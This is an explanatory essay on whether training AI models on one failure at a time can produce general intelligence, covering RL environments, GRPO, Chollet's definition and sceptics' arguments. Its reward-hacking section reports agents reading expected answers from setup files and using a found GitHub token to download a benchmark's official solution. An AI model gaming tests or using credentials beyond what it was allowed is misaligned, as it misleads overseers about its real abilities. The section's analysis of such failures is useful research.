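# Can fixing AI's failures one at a time produce general intelligence?

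## How a missing skill is trained into an AI model

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text such as answers, essays and computer code. With tools such as a web browser or a command line, it can also carry out work over many steps, and people call it an agent when it does. These systems do some things at expert level and fail at others that people find no harder. Developers often respond to such a failure with a targeted fix, or patch. People build training data, a task or a practice environment aimed at that failure, and the developer trains the model on it.

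Researchers disagree about whether enough of these fixes could produce general intelligence. Sceptics compare the practice to whack-a-mole because new failures keep appearing as old ones are fixed. Their opponents expect either that enough varied training will give a model a general ability to solve problems, or that AI systems will soon build the fixes themselves. Much of the argument depends on what a fix consists of and at what stage of a model's training it is added.

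### The stages of training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, and each time the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This stage takes most of the computing power and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Most developers don't publish the details, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a family of six models. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

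A pretrained model is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with an answer or with three more questions in the same style. Both are plausible ways to continue the text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later-stage training, calls this "knowledge without behavior". Supervised fine-tuning, the second stage, addresses it by training the model on examples of requests paired with good responses until it responds in the same way. For an agent, each example is the complete record of a successful job, command by command.

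The third stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks without being given worked solutions. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. When software can check the result, for instance by running tests on code, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards. The alternative is to train a second model to imitate human judgements of quality and use its scores. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum2 was trained without such a scoring model because all the tasks had an unambiguous check and errors in the learned scores could have obscured the training signal.

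The RL stage usually comes last and starts from the fine-tuned model, as in Mellum2. For the largest K2-Horizon model, however, the team ran RL first, in five separate domains. They merged the results into one model, tested it, and then fine-tuned it on worked examples aimed at the gaps the tests had exposed. Developers can therefore target a missing skill in either stage, by giving the model worked examples to imitate during fine-tuning or tasks to practise during RL.

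### One fix from start to finish

Barber and Denain describe the standard parts of an RL practice task in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people who build or use such tasks. The RL environment is the software in which the model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. The task is an instruction to the model, such as to build a table of revenue by region from raw data. The grader then compares the result with a reference solution. One spreadsheet environment may serve hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often holds a single task, such as fixing a bug in a project's code. The code is frozen at a moment when the bug makes some of the project's tests fail, and the grader runs the tests again after the model has worked on it.

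Specialised companies now build many of these tasks. One of them, Mechanize, sells RL environments to leading AI labs and does not train models itself. Its job description for prospective engineers covers every stage of a task, with one engineer responsible throughout.

The engineer begins by looking for a specific weakness in coding agents, then builds a task around it. Almost anything that agents struggle with could become a task, but the company finds it more efficient to identify the weakness first. This is harder than newcomers expect because they tend to underestimate current agents, so the company advises taking the first idea and making it ten times harder.

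One weakness on Mechanize's list is that agents ignore the conventions of the project they are working on. For example, an agent adds a feature to an application that supports several languages, but writes the English text directly into the page templates instead of passing it through the translation system, so the feature works only in English. A task aimed at this weakness would put the agent in a codebase with clear conventions and ask for a new feature. Ideally, the task would also include other difficulties, such as a demanding design problem, so that the agent has to follow the conventions while dealing with them.

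The engineer then builds the grader. Ordinary software tests can reliably establish that the new feature runs, but they only work if the instructions specify exactly what will be tested, and a task about noticing unwritten conventions loses its point if the prompt lists them. So the engineer also writes a rubric, a list of things to check, and has a second language model check the submitted code against it. This kind of grading is more flexible but sometimes gives different scores to the same work. Mechanize combines both methods.

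Most of the effort then goes into quality assurance. The engineer runs current models on the task many times, reads the transcripts and writes up why they fail. This is to confirm that the model lacks the skill, since a badly made task can produce the same low score. Mechanize describes two such tasks. In one, the grader checked for a particular parameter name that the agent had no way of knowing. In the other, the instructions told the model to push its work to "the main branch". The model pushed to the main branch of its own copy of the project, but the grader checked the original and gave a score of zero. Training on either task would reward lucky guesses about what the designer had in mind.

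When the task passes review, it goes to a lab, which can use it to train or test a model. The process takes one engineer about a week. Mechanize's engineers write little code by hand. They spend most of their time directing coding agents, which implement features, write tests and analyse other agents' transcripts. The engineers still choose the weakness and judge whether the task is fair. The company expects to automate more of the process, and also expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams.

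The effects of a fix on a model seldom become public, but *K2-Horizon* documents one case well. The team tested its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which an agent works through a live command-line session. Programs in such a session can run for a while without printing anything, and the model reacted badly to this. In 12.9% of trials, it got stuck in a loop, trying to interrupt, quit or kill something for five or more turns in a row. RL on other kinds of work only reduced that figure to 11.6%. The team then fine-tuned the model on worked examples that included sessions in the same terminal software, and the share of trials with loops fell below 1%.

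The training data explain the change. In the terminal-style part of the last batch of training data before reinforcement learning, the screen stayed unchanged 446 times, and the agent never waited next. In the new examples, the agent waited 70.1% of the time, and the model began to wait after training on them. This is good evidence that a fix can remove the failure it targets, but weaker evidence of any broader effect. The model's overall pass rate rose from 46.1% to 70.2% over the same stage, but that stage contained 330 billion tokens of varied examples, of which the waiting examples were a small part.

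### Why some tasks teach nothing

Reinforcement learning works only on tasks that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others, because the model learns from differences between its attempts. Training on worked examples does not have this requirement.

The reason lies in the arithmetic of a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, say eight, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

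*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the steps of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, and each success gets an advantage of about +1.6 while each failure gets about −0.5. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. The method then sets the advantages to zero, and the weights do not change.

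If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of such a wasted group of eight is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That chance is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, and about 85% for one it solves one time in fifty. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) tested a small model that had not yet had this training on a standard collection of 37,970 mathematics problems. On 51.4% of them, the model got either none or all of its eight attempts right. Choosing problems at random would therefore waste about half the effort.

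Task builders therefore aim for tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never completes may be impossible. Some developers still keep a few such tasks, because a model that improves on easier ones may later start to solve them. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%.

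Reinforcement learning, as *What Broke & Why* puts it, "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." If a skill is wholly absent, practice alone is not enough, and somebody has to supply worked examples first, or easier tasks that lead up to it. The limit is less strict than this suggests. When the *K2-Horizon* team trained a version of its model on office work, most of the gain came from solving reliably what the model had already solved sometimes, but the share of tasks on which all 32 attempts failed also dropped, from 9.3% to 1.9%.

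### Reward hacking

RL strengthens whatever behavior the grader scores highly. If a model can get a high score without doing the intended task, it may find that shortcut, and training will then make the shortcut more likely. This is called reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

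The *K2-Horizon* team checked its own test results for reward hacking. Its largest model had passed 500 of 712 trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Another AI model reviewed the full record of each pass and flagged 24 as reward hacking. Excluding those lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In some, the agent had read the expected answer in a setup file. In another, the agent had to recover a damaged database but accidentally deleted the file it needed. It then found an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, located the benchmark's public pages there, and downloaded the missing data along with the official solution.

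A false pass in those tests only distorts a score, but in training it also changes the model. The same team found that a token in its training setup had for a time given agents access to private files containing task solutions. If a grader lets false passes through, the score can rise while the model practises something other than the missing skill. This is one reason the builders spend so long reading transcripts.

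### Two meanings of general AI

Whether such fixes can add up to general AI depends on what the term means, and the two sides often define it differently.

By one definition, a general AI is a system that can do most of the cognitive work that people do. The best-known version is in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018 and reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on the idea. This kind of definition depends on the range of work a system can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that compares definitions, gives the main argument for this approach, which is that general AI matters because of its effect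 on work, so the definition measures what society cares about. The paper also objects that such definitions mix a claim about ability with the economics of putting a system to use.

Under the other definition, a general AI is a system that learns new things as efficiently as a person does. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a contest built on unfamiliar puzzles, holds this view and considers the economic definition a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. It argues that with unlimited training data, developers can make a system skilled at any given task, and that this skill hides how well the system copes with anything new. The idea comes from a 2019 definition by the AI researcher François Chollet. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) restates it as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and to solve problems that the system's designers did not prepare it for.

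The coding agent that ignored its project's conventions illustrates the difference between the two meanings. A new employee who makes the same mistake stops after being corrected once or twice. Suppose a lab gets its model to the same point with several hundred purpose-built tasks, and does the same for every other weakness that matters in software work. The model is now as good as the employee at this job by the first meaning, though it remains unclear whether anyone can repeat the process for all other jobs. By the second meaning, needing several hundred tasks is evidence that the model lacks something, however well it performs afterwards.

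## The objection that one fix per skill will never cover the world's work

The most common objection to targeted fixes is that nobody could repeat the process for every job. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, illustrates it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* with a dinner conversation he had with an AI researcher and a biologist who expected progress to be slow. Patel and the researcher asked the biologist what AI would struggle with. She said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. The researcher replied that classifying images is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that."

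Patel answers that training a model for this task would not be worthwhile. The model would learn what macrophages look like on slides prepared this particular lab's way, and somebody would then have to build another training pipeline for the lab's next small task. The biologist is worth employing because she learns such things from a few words of feedback or from her own experience.

People who make this objection seldom spell it out in full. It has four premises:

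1. A model gains a skill mainly when developers train it on that skill.
2. People have to design each of these fixes.
3. Real work consists of countless skills, many of which belong to one workplace or keep changing.
4. Fixes do not pool into a general ability that would supply the skills nobody trained.

The conclusion is that making fixes one at a time does not lead to general AI in the economic sense.

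### Do skills arrive one at a time?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that their skills don't come from a single, growing stock of intelligence. His evidence is that those skills are uneven. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet be nowhere near able to practise law and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He concludes from Mechanize's account of its week-long tasks that AI is advancing "one patch at a time".

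Beren Millidge (2025) reaches a similar view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* by comparing models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which were more plentiful and, more importantly, much closer to the abilities that developers measure. He compares Llama 2 to a child from the jungle sitting an exam, and Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for that exam since birth. The drilled child does far better without being any brighter, and would do worse at jungle skills that nobody tests.

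Millidge says he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence. He proposed testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same computing power, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Jerry Han later ran a similar experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. The newest data reduced the computing power needed to reach the same test score by a factor of 12, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

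This supports Millidge on the importance of data, but it is weak evidence on whether models gain skills one at a time. The experiment covered only pretraining, and most of the text collections were different selections from the same crawl of the web. None of the data came from experts demonstrating a particular skill. Better-chosen general text raised a combined score on ten fairly easy tests, a much broader gain than fixing one failure would bring. One result favours the objection. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and code, did worse than an older set of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han suspect that such specialised text helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions, though they had to extrapolate to get The Pile's figure.

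Zhengdong Wang, who worked on Google DeepMind's web-browsing agent Mariner, also gives the objection less support than Reed's quotation suggests. Reed quotes him as observing that larger models used to bring bundles of abilities, whereas developers now have to work to unlock each one. Wang's *2024 letter* (2024) attributes this complaint to AI doubters, who had in mind abilities such as following instructions and learning from examples in the prompt. Wang rejects the complaint by comparing AI to computer chips. Anyone who judged chips only by clock speed would have thought that progress stopped in the late 2000s, but manufacturers were improving them in other ways, such as by adding cores.

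The whack-a-mole comparison also appears in Wang's letter, where an imagined sceptic doubts that fixing one failure after another will ever produce everything people mean by intelligence. The sceptic mentions models that rank 9.11 as larger than 9.9. An imagined optimist replies that developers can add that question to the test, and the next model will answer it and still do everything the current one does. Wang predicts that AI will pass every test researchers can specify but fall short on abilities they struggle to specify, such as writing a classic novel. If he is right, the limit on fixes comes from the difficulty of specifying some skills and has little to do with how many skills there are.

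In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, describes the work much as Reed does but is more hopeful about where it leads. He calls the process piecemeal. To improve a model's use of one programming language, or its knowledge of a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. Teaching a model to use a web browser can take many simulated environments. People generalise much further from much less practice. Ng still expects piecemeal improvements, together with models' limited ability to generalise, to keep driving rapid progress, but he expects the work to take many more years.

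Ng accepts most of the first two premises but not the conclusion. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how far "limited" generalisation goes.

### Are there too many skills to fix?

Millidge argues that teaching AI every human skill one at a time would be extremely expensive and very slow, even with AI help. In August 2025 he put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI labs. The labs were paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions with worked answers. They were also paying for exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, and for recordings of people using them. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' reasoning directly into computer code.

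Patel goes further and argues that a predefined set of skills could not automate even a single job. A worker does a hundred things a day that call for judgement and knowledge picked up on the job. These tasks differ from person to person and from day to day. Reed, crediting Herbie Bradley, adds that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as firms adopt AI, so developers would always be preparing models for work that has since changed.

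Cost and change are different obstacles. If the number of skills is large but fixed, covering them is a matter of time and money. If new ones keep appearing, developers also have to outpace them. Suppose that developers make *f* fixes a year, that each fix brings its target skill and on average *k* others, and that *s* new skills appear each year. The number of skills that models lack then falls only if

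*f* × (1 + *k*) > *s*

The objection assumes that *k* is close to zero. In that case Patel is probably right, because every laboratory and office adds to *s* with its own procedures. But if an average fix also brings 99 related skills, a thousand fixes cover a hundred thousand skills. The objection that there are too many skills therefore depends on fixes not carrying over to other skills.

The objection also depends on what counts as a skill. Recognising macrophages on one lab's slides can count as a single skill or as a combination of two broader ones: noticing small differences between images, and following written instructions with a few examples. A model that was good at both might manage the task after reading the lab's notes and seeing some labelled slides, with no extra training. Patel doubts this because he sees no robust and efficient way for current models to pick up local skills.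 But that is a claim about how well models learn, and the number of local skills doesn't support it.

Teaching a model to use a computer is one fix that applies to many tasks. In remarks that Wang quotes, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that its Claude models could already analyse images, so the company gave them screenshots and trained them to indicate where to click and which keys to press. He said that this took "not all that much additional training". In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of common desktop tasks such as finding a lost file or filling in a spreadsheet, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

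Many jobs involve operating software, so this kind of training is useful for much more work than a fix for one lab's slides. But training a model to use a spreadsheet program doesn't teach it which figures a particular manager distrusts, and Patel's objection is about that kind of knowledge. The OSWorld scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from practice on very similar tasks.

### What does the labs' spending reveal?

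Millidge and Patel draw a second conclusion from the trade in training tasks, and it doesn't depend on how many skills there are to cover. Millidge argues that if models need data made this carefully, they must still lack "the critical core of learning" that a real general AI would have. This moved him slightly towards expecting general AI later.

Patel applies the same reasoning to the labs. If they expected their models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to pay for environments that teach a model to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. One reply is that the labs only want to create an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the learning problem. Patel answers that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill at making PowerPoint slides, which the labs are also training. He infers that the labs expect models to keep generalising poorly,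 and Reed repeats the argument with approval.

In several cases, labs with different expectations would buy the same things, so those purchases are not evidence of what the labs expect.

Building a skill into a model may be cheaper than having each copy learn it on the job. If a model learned as quickly as a person and needed an hour to master a new spreadsheet program, 100,000 companies using it would need 100,000 hours of learning between them. A lab would rather pay a few engineers to spend some weeks on training tasks and ship the model with the skill built in. Patel points out that people do not rehearse every program they might use, but people also cannot copy a skill to one another, as a lab can by copying a trained model.

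Patel anticipates this reply and partly accepts it. He agrees that it makes sense to build in fluency with browsers and terminals, and he thinks the ability to share knowledge between copies will be one of the main advantages of general AI. But he answers that people underrate how many company-specific skills most jobs require. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks common skills are enough to do a job. It doesn't support his inference from spending, though, because the purchases he mentions are for common tools (browsers and Excel in the essay, Slack and PowerPoint in the interview). An AI developer that wanted to avoid teaching the same thing 100,000 times would buy these too. Purchases aimed at the habits of a single laboratory would be much stronger evidence for his view.

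The labs also need revenue now. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The company has to order data centres a year or two before it can use them, and he said that overestimating growth by even a year could bankrupt it. A company in that position has good reason to train its models to make slides if customers will pay for them, whatever it thinks about the route to general AI. That reason holds even though Patel is right that a researcher does not need PowerPoint.

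Labs replace their models quickly, which strengthens the point. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, explains the labs' behaviour by noting that more reinforcement learning and more data clearly work, while learning on the fly does not yet. The commentary also raises the question of what would happen to anything a model learned on the fly when a new model replaces it a couple of months later. A training task bought this spring can go into a model sold this summer. Buying it suggests that the lab does not expect a model that makes the task unnecessary within those months, but it is poor evidence of what the lab expects in three years.

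Amodei gave Patel another explanation, at least for Anthropic's purchases. He said the company wants enough variety in reinforcement learning for the model to generalise, as happened with pretraining, and does not aim to teach every skill this way. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a narrow collection of literary text, and it generalised poorly to other kinds of writing. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, generalised much better. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to produce similar gains in generalisation as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

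Amodei is describing his own company's intentions, and he has a commercial interest in being right. Reed is not persuaded. He would expect the companies to have shown compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises after investing heavily in it for well over a year, but all he hears from Amodei is a weak analogy with GPT-2. Reed concedes that he may be mischaracterising reinforcement learning. He also notes that Mechanize, whose account of its work he uses as evidence, appears to agree with Amodei.

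Mechanize's method is compatible with either view. A developer who wants variety also has to buy tasks that current models sometimes fail, because the models would learn nothing from tasks they always pass. Each task will then look like a patch for one weakness, even if the training improves many other skills. The week an engineer spends on a failure shows how much work it takes to build the task. To learn how far the benefit spreads, researchers have to train a model on some skills and test it on others.

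Patel has better evidence from robotics for his view of the models. With very little practice, a person can learn to steer an existing robot by remote control and do useful work with it, so the hardware is good enough for that work. But developers who want a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry by itself have to collect data in a thousand different homes. Only the learner differs between the two cases, so the comparison does not depend on guessing a company's motives. It supports the claim that people learn from much less experience than models do, but it does not show that a model trained in those thousand homes would fail in the next one.

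People who expect rapid progress accept much of this. Amodei called it a "genuine puzzle" that models train on trillions of words when people encounter far fewer, though he guessed that it would not matter. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which argues that AI could automate most work quickly, describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited. The labs' spending adds little to what both sides already accept about current models, and it doesn't show how long the weakness will last.

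### Must models either learn on the job or remain far from general AI?

Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which makes all the skills the labs build into them pointless, or they won't, which means general AI is not imminent. He is addressing people who expect general AI soon and are also enthusiastic about the current expansion of reinforcement learning.

Patel's dilemma covers every possibility, since models either will or will not learn on the job soon. But both of the consequences Patel draws are open to doubt.

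Even if models soon learn on the job, "pointless" is too strong a word for building in skills one at a time, though not every fix will be worthwhile. The built-in skills will have earned money in the meantime, and it may still be cheaper to teach the common ones once. They could also make later learning easier. An accountant who already knows spreadsheets can spend the first week in a new job learning how the company keeps its books, and the same could be true of a model. Varied practice might even teach a model how to learn. One reader's reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that training in enough different environments might produce agents that work out unfamiliar situations as they go, keeping notes for themselves.

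Amodei thinks general AI might be close even if models do not soon learn on the job, because most work may not require it. Pretraining and reinforcement learning already give a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and it can also learn from whatever it reads during a session. He told Patel that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code at the start of a task. Amodei did not claim to be sure that this would be enough. Anthropic was also working on learning that lasts beyond a session, which he gave a good chance of success within a year or two.

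Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code itself records much of what a newcomer has to learn. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. He rates a model's choice of the best clips from a transcript at about seven out of ten, and he has no way to help the model improve over time as he would an employee. The commentary on the interview disputes this too. Its author would bet that Claude could do most of an editor's tasks if it kept detailed notes and got as much human attention over six months as a new editor does. Neither of them reports having tried this.

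The disagreement is therefore about how much of the knowledge a job requires can be written down and given to a model at the start of a session. For jobs where this is easy, a model may not need lasting learning, and Patel's second consequence fails. That consequence looks much stronger for work like his editors', where much of the knowledge is taste that nobody has recorded. Neither Patel nor Amodei estimates how much of the world's work is of each kind.

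Patel's own forecast also makes the choice less stark. He expects learning on the job to arrive gradually, as learning from examples in a prompt did. GPT-3 showed that learning from prompts was possible, and developers have been improving it ever since. He thought labs would probably release a first version of lasting learning in 2026, and that it might take another five to ten years to reach human level. In the meantime, models would learn some things at work and rely on built-in skills for the rest. Patel expects AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

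On a gradual path like this, fixes could be useful for years and still fall short of general AI. The path could also end sooner than Patel expects. Forethought suggests that AI systems doing AI research could find a much more efficient way to learn, and that a few months of ordinary data might then be enough to learn most jobs. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would make that discovery.

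## The objection that trained skill is not intelligence

Even if the labs covered every skill that people use at work, some sceptics would deny that the result was general intelligence, because it would be a stock of existing skills rather than an ability to learn new ones. This form of the objection does not depend on how many skills there are or what each one costs.

### Buying skill

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is the source of the argument that unlimited training data can hide a system's weakness at anything new. Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill with this data or by writing their own knowledge of a task into the program.

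Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table. A program stores a good response for every situation it has seen, and in a new situation it uses the response for the most similar one it has stored. Developers can generate unlimited examples of play for a video game, so a program like this could master any video game. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, it took only days for players who were not champions to find ways to beat it reliably.

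Skill is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that also help with learning other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. For the same reason, a high exam score can be good evidence of general ability in a student but poor evidence of it in a model.

Chollet therefore turns his definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring skills, into a formula. Slightly simplified in notation, it is:

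intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ ( *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ) ]

The scope is the set of tasks that matter to whoever is measuring and that the system can learn to do well enough. For each task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as good enough and *ω* is the value of reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of training that get the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each, so a system that often fails to learn the task gets a lower result.

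The other three terms measure information. Chollet defines the solution as the shortest computer program that does the task well enough, then asks where the program's contents come from.

- Priors (*P*) are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training starts.
- Experience (*E*) is the relevant information that training provides and that is still new to the system, divided by the length of the solution. If the system needs to see a fact ten times before absorbing it, the fact counts about ten times.
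- Generalization difficulty (*GD*) is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles every training example perfectly. It is zero if that program would also pass the test.

Two systems can get the same score and differ greatly in intelligence. Suppose, for example, the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and set *ω*, *θ* and *p* to 1. Two learners each start with 100 of those bits, so *P* is 0.1. They study the same examples, which leave 500 bits for them to work out, so *GD* is 0.5. The first learner absorbs the examples at once and receives 400 bits of useful information, so *E* is 0.4. The second has to go through them repeatedly, and the information still new to it on each pass adds up to 9,900 bits, so *E* is 9.9. Both then pass the test with the same score.

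First learner: 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1

Second learner: 0.5 / (0.1 + 9.9) = 0.05

By this measure, the first learner is twenty times as intelligent. If a developer gave the second learner extra examples covering every situation in the test, the shortest program that fits the training examples would also pass the test. *GD* would then fall to zero, and the task would add nothing to the system's intelligence even if the system got a perfect score.

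A fix that improves only the task it targets adds skill without adding intelligence in Chollet's sense, so the whack-a-mole objection is true by definition for such fixes. A fix could increase intelligence in this sense only if it made the model quicker to learn other things. Chollet's formula cannot show whether training does that.

No one can calculate Chollet's formula for a real model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet hoped that researchers would work with approximations. He also wrote that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that he did not offer his as the one true one.

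### Patching by hand

*François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises an August 2024 talk in which Chollet applied this argument to language models. He said much of their apparent progress on known weaknesses came from people fixing one failure at a time, which he called a game of whack-a-mole.

In one of Chollet's examples, early versions of ChatGPT were asked whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, and answered that they weigh the same. That is the right answer to a trick question, common on the internet, in which both weigh one kilo. Chollet said that developers had since patched this question by treating it as a special case, but that it was still very easy to find new questions of the same kind that the model got wrong. He estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 people worked full time on writing and labelling training data.

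The labs' spending on expert-written examples confirms that such a workforce exists, but it does not show how any particular failure disappeared. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model stopped failing because somebody trained it on the question or because it became better at reading questions in general.

### When later success counts for nothing

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala describes simple tasks that leading models failed. He takes the failures as strong evidence that current methods will not reach general AI without new breakthroughs. But he also says that if later models succeed at all of these tasks, "that will not update my position at all."

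Sotala's first task was to find the smallest number of moves between two arrangements of a sliding puzzle, which had six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. Claude 3.7 produced a solution in which pieces vanished and reappeared, although it had "double-checked" its work several times. Other models moved pieces diagonally, which the rules did not allow. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, but an online solver needed only 15. Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable search method. He then gave it the puzzle, and it wrote a program and found the 15-move answer.

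He saw similar lapses in fiction. In one story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket, and Claude later had her touch the item in her pocket. In another, two federal agents with law-enforcement powers needed to get into a hospital, and Claude suggested they pose as health inspectors.

Sotala agrees that a little training would remove any of these failures. He is worried because the models failed despite having already trained on a vast amount of similar material. He concludes that they apply the nearest familiar pattern without really examining the problem, and that they will do the same with any new problem.

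It can be reasonable to learn from a failure and ignore a later success. Before publication, nobody had a reason to train a model on these exact tasks, so the results were evidence about its general ability. Afterwards, a lab could add them to the training data. Let *q* be the probability that a model with no better general ability would now pass because of such training, and assume that a model with better general ability would certainly pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has better general ability by 1/*q*. The odds double if *q* is one half, but barely change if *q* is close to 1, which is Sotala's position.

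So a success can be dismissed only if patching is nearly certain, and the comments under Sotala's post include a case where it was not. One reader gave the sliding puzzle to o1, which OpenAI had released before Sotala wrote the post and so could not have trained on it. It found the right answer by writing and running a search program. Another reader got the 15-move answer from o4-mini on the day OpenAI released that model. These were single attempts, and the search method is standard, but o1 chose it without a hint, which Claude had failed to do. Google's Gemini 2.5 named the right method but did not run it, and gave a wrong answer of 23.

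Sotala's view is testable even though he doesn't count these particular successes, because he predicts that models will keep showing puzzling weaknesses at important things nobody has trained them to do. This prediction is hard to refute as it stands, since a determined search will find some odd weakness in almost any system, including a person. Researchers could test it properly by writing new problems, keeping them secret, and comparing how often successive models fail.

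One commenter, who had spent months on the question, recommended randomly generated problems for this reason. But he pointed out that even with these, nobody has a principled way to say which problems are new to a model that has read much of what people have written. A sceptic can therefore explain any failure by calling the problem unfamiliar and any success by calling it familiar.

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a 2024 episode of his podcast, Patel raised the case of Gemini 1.5 with Chollet. Google had given the model a dictionary and grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and it learned to translate into that language during the session. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data and reused it, but he offered no way to check this.

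Elsewhere in the interview, though, he said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data. He thought that a language model scoring 80% on his puzzle test would "quite possibly" be on track for general AI, provided that nobody had trained it to anticipate the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 later passed 80% on the first version of that test, so whether it meets his standard now depends mostly on whether it was trained to anticipate them.

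Sotala also said he would take the idea that current methods could reach general AI more seriously if larger models began to generalise better again at the rate they once had. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would not change the overall picture, but he lowered this to 30% at most after a discussion in the comments. He had realised that such models might learn broadly useful habits, such as checking whether anything they have written contradicts what came before, which would catch the jacket mistake and many others that nobody had listed.

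Other readers disputed what the failures show. The commenter who recommended random problems had once collected the strongest examples he could find of things language models could not do, and four months later models had improved on them dramatically. He thought the long record of failed predictions about their limits should make people careful. Sotala answered that the record also supports the opposite view, because people have predicted that each new model would finally do more than apply templates, and he thinks they have been wrong each time.

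### Frozen skills

Sotala infers slow or shallow learning from odd mistakes. In late 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, tried to measure it directly by comparing how much practice people and machines need to master the strategy game StarCraft II. According to the writer, AlphaStar, a system from Google's AI lab DeepMind, first imitated human games and then played against itself for 60,000 years' worth of games to reach Grandmaster, the highest league. The writer deliberately overestimated human practice by assuming that a professional has played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. That comes to about 23 years of play, so the person still learned more than 2,500 times as fast.

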